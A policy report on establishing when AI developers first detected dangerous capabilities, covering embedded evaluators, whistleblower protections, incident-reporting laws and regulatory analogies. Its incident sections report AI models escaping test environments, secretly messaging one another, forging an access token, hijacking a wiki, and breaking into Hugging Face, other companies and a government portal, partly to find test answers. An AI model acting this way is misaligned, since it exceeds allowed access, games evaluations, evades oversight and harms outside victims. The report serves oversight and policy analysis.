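METR helps establish dates by stating when it made its observations. In its November 9 summary, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and dated that observation to September 23. Readers therefore know that Anthropic had a version this strong at least 47 days before the summary was published. METR also identified that version as "Model 3 Early" in its assessment of research at Anthropic, so readers can connect the two records.

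METR presumably holds many more dates than it publishes. It has six levels of confidentiality and puts the evaluation timelines of nonpublic models at the most restricted one (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know these timelines, and they refer to the models by codename.

Some of those records might be relevant to the Mythos Preview dispute. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. That period includes February 24, when Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, and March 8, the earliest determination date that would have made the April analysis timely. If Anthropic discussed the model's risks with METR in those weeks, METR has an outside record of what the company thought at the time. Anthropic could let METR release the dates without the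 rest of the record.

### METR's working terms

METR's terms vary by project, even with the same company. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 under a standard nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish the evaluation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was also subject to strict terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, however, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

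| METR's work | Published | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation | 2025 | Withhold approval |
| Claude Opus 5.5 summary | September 22, 2026 | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | October 20, 2026 | Veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | November 5, 2026 | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say so |
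| Claude Mythos 5.2 summary | November 9, 2026 | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |

The November 5 terms are the most useful for a reader because they let METR disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

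A company could redact a detection date for the reason Anthropic gave here, that it might speed up other developers. A reader would then know that the evaluator had seen the date, so a regulator would at least know whom to ask.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which would naturally cover the 30-day clause.

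Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR internal access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised, and proposed that legislation include them (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Johnson lists METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as having employee-like access (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

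The METR team was therefore in place before Anthropic made its determination about automated research in early November. The team may know, or be able to find out, the exact date. For events in February, it would have to rely on whatever records Anthropic has kept.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the access Transluce received "not comparable" to that. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is one of four organizations in the program OpenAI announced on November 16, along with Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire.

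None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The lack of Slack access makes it much harder to establish when somebody first detected a capability, because the best evidence may be a message such as "have you seen this score?"

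Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, under terms that can make it hard to publish a detection date. Suppose the researcher in the example worked at OpenAI and wanted to tell Apollo about reading the file on March 20, three days before the official date. Unless OpenAI had pre-approved the researcher for such conversations, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

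Apollo also couldn't publish what the researcher said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, such as from an access log. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

This rule is fairly reasonable, because people misremember things and a company should have a chance to correct them. A public refusal to confirm a simple date would also be informative. But the rule gives OpenAI advance warning of what an employee has said, which could discourage employees from saying it.

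Transluce has six weeks of access, starting in early December. It can review many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, which might include useful dates, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, for which the public record of dates is weakest. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so it could learn of a late detection without the public finding out.

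These are pilots. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but doesn't think it meets Altman's promise. None of the four projects is about when OpenAI detected a capability. METR's comes closest because METR will be able to sample checkpoints and past evaluation records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it will be looking for misaligned behavior.

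### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by December 31 under a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company might satisfy the pledge with evaluators who test models and never examine its compliance records. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November program as fulfilling the accord.

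Little has been made public about what the auditors will do beyond monitoring model safety. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have common standards to audit against.

These audits, like Anthropic's existing procedural review, could find full compliance without establishing a detection date. The January standards could prevent that by requiring companies to log every result above a preset level, its date, and who first opened it.

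The auditor would also need to choose the right records. Auditors often check a sample, which works well for widespread problems. If staff had escalated 10 percent of results late, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). But a dispute over a threshold may depend on a single record. If staff had escalated only one result out of 500 late, a sample of 25 would have a 5 percent chance of including it, so the auditor should check every result above the preset level.

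### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test some models before release under agreements with the developers. The two agencies' records show when they received a model and when they first saw a strong result. They may also receive private notices, some now required by law.

Much of this is hard to publish, especially results on weapons or cyberattacks. A journalist's request for the records would often fail, because British freedom of information law has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information given in confidence, and the American law exempts confidential business information. An institute could still confirm a date, such as the day it received a model, without revealing any test results, though it might need the developer's permission and might not want to endanger a voluntary arrangement.

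### What employees can report, and to whom

Companies have internal channels for reporting breaches of their safety policies. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, staff could report suspected noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board.

An employee's report of noncompliance is also a dated record. If someone at the invented developer had complained on April 1 that nobody was acting on the March 16 score, the complaint would prove that an employee knew about the score by then. But staff can report noncompliance only if a rule applies. Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for a determination, so an employee who watched the company take three months to decide might have no breach to report.

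California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The developer may not prevent them from reporting this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors about reports at least quarterly.

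These protections cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to open the results file might not qualify, and a contractor would not. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report suspected violations of the law, but slow decision-making may not break any law.

SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may safely tell. An employee who gives METR a detection date therefore has much less protection under the statute than one who gives the same date to the attorney general.

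European rules are broader in some respects. The EU's whistleblower directive, which also applies to breaches of the AI Act, protects contractors and former workers as well as employees, and it covers public disclosure in limited circumstances. In the United States, if a company gave investors a false date, an employee could also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission under securities law. The commission bars companies from impeding such reports and can pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the penalties if they exceed $1 million.

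### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

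The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and denied being the source of a leak to the press.

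Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. The three have an interest in defending their conduct, and OpenAI has an interest in defending its decision. A company needs to be able to enforce confidentiality, and having an outside evaluator doesn't mean staff should be free to share anything with anyone.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the previous week. They are not neutral observers, but the fear is easy to believe. If METR's technical contact could lose a job in a dispute over communicating with METR, a researcher who remembers seeing a result early will probably hesitate to mention it.

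OpenAI's November rules could make some of these conversations safer, because a pre-approved employee has explicit permission to talk. But OpenAI decides who is pre-approved, and the person who first noticed a capability may not be on the list.

### Who controls the evaluator

In all of these company arrangements, the developer chooses the evaluator. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may not meet that standard, because it announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

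METR is more financially independent. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it accepts a significant amount of free model use. It can afford to turn this money down, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that money is only one of the threats to METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

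METR criticized the February Risk Report, which is evidence against the suggestion that it is too friendly with Anthropic to disagree. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both let readers see what METR had thought before the changes, and is good practice for any record that might later matter in a dispute.

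Gyges is more convincing about authority. METR thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the research threshold by July, but under Anthropic's policy only Anthropic could determine that it had. METR could publish its disagreement but could not trigger the policy's deadlines. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI's own governing bodies still make the decision.

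Developers have some good reasons to keep control of access. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw but less so for a missed deadline, which a company can't fix by delaying disclosure.

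In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should concentrate on publishing evidence. Dates are an exception. If a company says its safety committee reached a decision on April 13, an evaluator who can read the minutes can probably check that in an afternoon. Anthropic has not yet given a determination date for either Mythos Preview or its research threshold, so METR has no date to check.

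## Notification laws and late incident reports

Most deadlines in the main AI notification laws in the United States and Europe start when a model has caused harm or misbehaved, when it goes on the market, or when its training uses a certain amount of computing power. None starts when a developer first sees a dangerous capability in a test, so a developer can usually comply without ever reporting when it first detected one. In 2026 some companies also took weeks to disclose incidents, and outsiders couldn't always tell whether a company had noticed late or had noticed in time and kept quiet.

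### Incident reports in three states

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

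Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, materializes and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

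Only the deception rule can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers a model's actions rather than its capabilities. A test score showing that a model could coach a novice through making a chemical weapon is not an incident. Although the legislature required reports only of incidents, it does seem to have had capabilities in mind. It wrote in its findings that prompt reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

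New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on January 1, 2027, use nearly the same definition but allow only 72 hours for reporting. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they start either then or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, but the Act doesn't specify which applies if the two differ.

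Suppose the hypothetical developer's results file had recorded a qualifying incident instead of a test score. The researcher understood it on March 23, and the committee confirmed it on April 13. In Illinois the report would be due on March 26. In New York the developer could argue that it was due on April 16. In California the deadline would be April 7 if the researcher's discovery counts as the company's, or April 28 if the company "discovers" an incident only when its committee confirms it.

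Illinois has the best rule of the three for this purpose, because a company can't extend the deadline by postponing a meeting. Even under that rule, a file that nobody has opened wouldn't start the reporting period.

All three states ask for the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it. An official who receives a report on April 7 about an event on March 16 can't tell from those dates whether the report is on time. Adding the discovery date would be a simple improvement. The public will see less than officials do, because the reports are exempt from public-records laws. The states will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

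### Releases and internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but it doesn't have to include the dates of the tests.

This duty addresses a complaint from 2025 that companies released models before publishing their model cards, which are short documents on a model's tests and limits. Companies then had only voluntary promises to keep. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. SB 53 makes no general exception for experimental releases, but it doesn't count giving a model to outsiders as a release if this is mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

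Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of whether their own use of a model could lead to a catastrophe. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York has a similar rule, but the state must agree to any other schedule.

If the hypothetical developer sent its summaries on the last day of each quarter, the first one after its April 13 determination would go out on June 30. That would be 99 days after the researcher read the score and seven weeks after the public release. Even then, the company could reasonably leave the score out, because the summary covers internal use and a test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon mainly concerns outside users.

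### The European duty to notify

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring notification of a capability. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The two weeks can start earlier, when the developer learns that the model *will* meet this condition.

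In practice, the amount of computation used in training usually determines when this notification period starts. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A 60-day training run that uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady pace passes that level on its second day, and the developer can predict this before the run begins. The Commission then learns that a large model is coming, but not whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

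Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The act's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Duty | What triggers it | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who receives it |
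|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident report | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if imminent |
| New York: incident report, from 2027 | Nearly the same definition | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if imminent |
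| Illinois: incident report, from 2027 | Nearly the same definition | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority if imminent |
| California: internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
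| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially changed model | Release | By release | The public |
| EU: systemic-risk notification | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | When the model meets the condition, or the developer knows it will | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU: serious-incident report | Serious incident | Under the Code, awareness of the model's involvement | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the Code | AI Office |
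| EU: model documentation | Placing a model on the market | Release | Ready by release | AI Office; part of it on request |

Unreleased models are a weak point in the European system. A legal analysis in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company could argue that the duties to test models and report incidents don't yet apply to a dangerous model it uses only internally.

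### What a regulator could ask for later

A regulator that receives no notice of a capability might still work out later when it was first observed. The AI Office has the strongest powers for this. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able since August 2, 2026 to request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require corrective measures. It could ask a developer for the access log of a results file if the EU AI Act covers the model.

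The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to ask often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. It cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

SB 53's reporting rules don't give the Office of Emergency Services a similar power to demand test records. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but this requirement doesn't cover a results file that was never used in a published document. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but these will cover the act's rules on safety frameworks and not those on incident reports, so auditors won't have to check whether developers met the 72-hour reporting deadline.

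As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act required developers to record and keep their test results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, according to the National Law Review. An investigator could have used these records to narrow down when a model crossed a capability threshold. The governor signed a replacement text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text's transparency and reporting rules do not include this requirement.

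The original trigger was also broader. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a reportable safety incident as an event that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Examples in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* include a model acting autonomously in ways no user requested, which would probably have covered several of the 2026 events. A high test score might not have counted, because the examples concern misconduct and security failures.

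### Hugging Face: a delay in noticing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI learned of the intrusion about a week after it ended, but had seen warning signs much earlier. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

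| Date | What the models did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through an internal software server | Around this time, a team saw models leaving one another messages and gaining forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary |
| July 5 | Had taken administrator control of the server | Responders found this and took the server offline |
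| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about the intrusion |
| July 16–17 | – | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| July 19 | Attacked more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert started an investigation |
| July 20 | – | OpenAI connected its models to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | – | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI noticed the intrusion seven days after it ended. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. It credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity but didn't say when. Paganini (2026), relaying a Reuters account, pointed out that OpenAI had noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI's own dates, published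 five weeks after the first post, are consistent with that criticism.

OpenAI says it missed the earlier signs because the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't grasp the significance of the messages between models. It acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Detection is hard to date in cases like this because the date depends on whose understanding counts as the company's. Responders already knew on June 27 that models were using the server to send messages and reach other systems.

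Under a rule based on capability, the reporting period might start on July 5 or 6. On July 6, OpenAI told the server software's developer about the flaw its models had exploited. By then, some staff knew that a model could find an unknown flaw in real software and use it to take control of a system. A 72-hour deadline counted from July 5 would have passed on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

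No reporting deadline existed for the July 5 discovery. Even if the Illinois law had been in force, OpenAI could have disputed whether the discovery was a critical safety incident, because no one had been hurt. The deception rule might have applied, since the models had forged an access token to trick the server, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But OpenAI could have replied that tricking a server isn't the same as a model deceiving its developer. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state definitions.

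The report also adds an event to the timeline of OpenAI's Astra model. On July 19, a different unreleased model from the same family regained administrator access to OpenAI's server. That was 18 days before the earlier of the two dates OpenAI has given for its Astra determination. The incident is only weak evidence about Astra itself, because the model had different final training and used keys and code left behind by earlier attacks. But it gave OpenAI a reason to look closely at Astra before August.

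### The European inquiry

OpenAI's dispute with the EU is more about how much it disclosed than how quickly. EU officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic had announced in late July that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on July 20, the Code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach ran until July 25. The private notice was well within that limit, though it may not have contained everything a formal report requires. The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until August 2.

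On August 29, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal information requests to AI companies. Huxiu counts more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October, Virkkunen described requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

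Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these events. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the attack caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines do treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

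The exclusion for research models could also matter. OpenAI says that a prototype it never intended to release drove most of the attack. But the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, so it is harder to argue that the whole incident falls outside the act.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesperson wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether the company reported "without undue delay". OpenAI's explanation, according to PYMNTS, was that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behavior.

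OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv asked the Commission about it for the article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

### Medicare and Gemini: delays in telling

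OpenAI was much slower to disclose a breach of the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. After discovering that one of its agents had broken in, the company waited a month to tell the government, then sent an email to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. By September 23 the breach was public. OpenAI apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

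That explanation fits OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, under which OpenAI investigates an incident, analyzes whether it is legally reportable, and then gathers information for the authorities. OpenAI commits to meeting legal deadlines. But if no law clearly requires a report, the process doesn't require the company to tell the victim before the investigation ends.

OpenAI had shared preliminary findings about Hugging Face within a day, so it could evidently report quickly when it wanted to. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack, had announced it, and had found traces of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The delay mattered more for the Australian government, which apparently learned of its breach from OpenAI's email and couldn't check for damage or close the security gap before then.

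Google's delay is harder to interpret. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta don't report when Google or the three companies found out, or what reason Google gave for the wait.

| Incident | Delay in noticing | Delay in telling | Company's explanation |
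|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 days after the intrusion ended | Same day to the victim, one day to the public | Leaders missed the significance of earlier signs |
| Medicare portal | Not reported | One month to the government | Waited to finish its investigation |
| Gemini | Not reported | Up to nearly two months to the public | None reported |

Google's own delay was almost the full two months if the outside lab told it promptly, but only about two weeks if the lab took six weeks to understand what had happened. The deadlines in the state laws run from when the *developer* discovers or learns of an incident, so a slow outside tester could postpone the deadline without anyone breaking the law. A contract could prevent this by requiring testers to report such events within a day.

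### Proposals for reporting capabilities

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report the results of adversarial safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before that rule became final. Quarterly reports would have been too infrequent to settle a 30-day dispute over a detection date, unless companies also had to state when staff first saw each result.

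US law currently imposes no general duty to disclose alarming new capabilities that haven't yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). One federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would probably have covered the messages and internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May. It might not cover a model that answers 27 of 40 questions about chemical weapons, because answering them isn't an attempt to evade oversight. Senators are also considering a duty of care, which would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable precautions.

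In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say that how to sort incoming reports is one of the choices that will shape how the law works. A duty to report capabilities would make that sorting more important.

Under securities law, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The deadline runs from the company's own decision, much like Anthropic's 30-day clause, but the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. A capability rule could use the same wording. Developers could still use judgment about what a score means, but a regulator would have grounds to question a three-month wait.

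The main practical objection is that agencies would receive too many false alarms. Banks and other financial firms in the United States filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023, partly because filing a report is safer than explaining later why they didn't. AI developers facing fines would have the same incentive.

But there are far fewer AI developers than banks. Suppose twelve companies each test for five dangerous capabilities every week, or 3,120 tests a year. If 2 percent produced a false alarm, the agency would receive about 62 mistaken reports a year, a little more than one a week. Requiring a report only the first time a model passes a given trigger would reduce the number. A small expert team could handle that many reports, though an emergency office with no AI specialists might struggle.

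Premature reports could also spread dangerous information. An attacker who stole a detailed report from the agency could use its account of how a model found a flaw, or which questions about a pathogen the model answered. A company might reasonably want to confirm a result and limit access to it before reporting it.

That is a good reason to keep the first notice short. It could contain the model's codename, the type of capability, the date staff first saw the result, and a salted hash of the test record. The company could keep the record on its premises for inspection, and withdraw the notice with a written reason if the alarm proved false. Even a short notice would show which capabilities a company was close to reaching, so the agency would have to restrict access to the notices, as the state laws already require for reports on internal use.

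## How regulators and courts prove when a company knew

Some regulators in older industries can date a company's knowledge of a problem from the day a competent employee saw the evidence, or from the day a careful company would have seen it, rather than the day the company decided it had a problem. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a company because it should have known, whether or not it did. AI laws don't yet apply this idea to capability tests, but a few existing laws could punish a developer for breaking its published framework or giving a false date.

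### Four ways to start a clock

American public companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. They must make that determination "without unreasonable delay after discovery", as Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* explains. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in 2023, its examples of unreasonable delay included deliberately holding a board committee's meeting later than usual and rewriting the company's incident procedures to allow more time, neither of which would breach Anthropic's 30-day clause.

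Companies wanted a guarantee that the SEC wouldn't second-guess their timing. The SEC refused, but according to a summary on JD Supra, following normal internal practices is enough to show good faith. A company whose normal practices are slow therefore has some protection.

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, a company must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. European guidance treats a company as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The company must also document every breach well enough for the regulator to check whether the company met the deadline.

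American rules on dangerous consumer products are the most detailed about whose knowledge counts as the company's. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) treats a firm as having information once it reaches any employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. The information should normally reach the person responsible for reporting within five working days. The firm can investigate for up to ten working days, or longer if it can justify the delay. Once the evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that a reportable hazard exists, the firm has 24 hours to report it.

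The Commission also assumes that a firm knows "what it would have known if it had exercised due care", so leaving complaints unread doesn't protect it. A firm can report early and still deny that the product is defective. In its full report, it must state when and how it obtained the information and give a chronology that starts with the first information that led to the report. The state AI laws require neither the statement nor the chronology.

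In the US nuclear industry, a company must evaluate a possible safety defect within 60 days of discovering it or send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report, according to the regulation in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal rules). NRC's *Part 21 Reports* lists an interim report from January 2026 about a relay at the FitzPatrick plant in New York. The regulation defines discovery as completing the document that first identifies the problem, so the 60 days may not start if an employee notices a problem but doesn't write it down.

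Suppose each of these rules applied to the hypothetical developer, whose software recorded the worrying score on March 16. The researcher read the score and wrote a note about it on March 23, and the committee made its determination on April 13.

| Rule | Clock starts with | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | The committee's determination, April 13 | April 17, if three weeks was a reasonable time to decide |
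| GDPR | The researcher's awareness, March 23 | March 26 |
| Consumer products | The researcher's awareness, March 23 | April 14 at the latest |
| Consumer products, if a careful firm would have read the file at once | The results file, March 16 | April 7 at the latest |
| Nuclear | The researcher's note, March 23 | May 22, for a finished evaluation or an interim report |

The consumer-product deadlines allow the full five and ten working days, plus 24 hours. The week when nobody read the file matters only in the fourth row, which applies constructive knowledge.

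### Twitter and the missing entry on a ticket

A software bug could make a Twitter user's protected posts public when the user changed their email address on an Android phone. It affected at least 88,726 people in Europe. Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible for European users' data, reported the breach on January 8, 2019. It said it had learned of the breach the day before, which would have put the report well within the 72-hour limit.

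The Irish regulator reconstructed a longer history in the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Twitter International Company* (2020):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 26, 2018 | A contractor receives an outsider's report of the bug |
| December 29 | The contractor rates the bug low risk and sends a ticket to Twitter's American parent company |
| January 2, 2019 | The parent's security team reads the ticket |
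| January 3 | The parent's lawyers decide that it may be a personal data breach |
| January 4 | Staff open an incident ticket but forget to add the data protection officer |
| January 7 | The officer hears about the breach in a meeting |
| January 8 | The Irish company notifies the regulator |

The Commission accepted that the Irish company had no actual knowledge of the breach until January 7 but found that it should have known by January 3 at the latest. The parent processed data on the Irish company's behalf, and the Irish company was responsible for making sure the parent told it about any breach. The Irish company's deadline to report was therefore January 6, but it reported on January 8.

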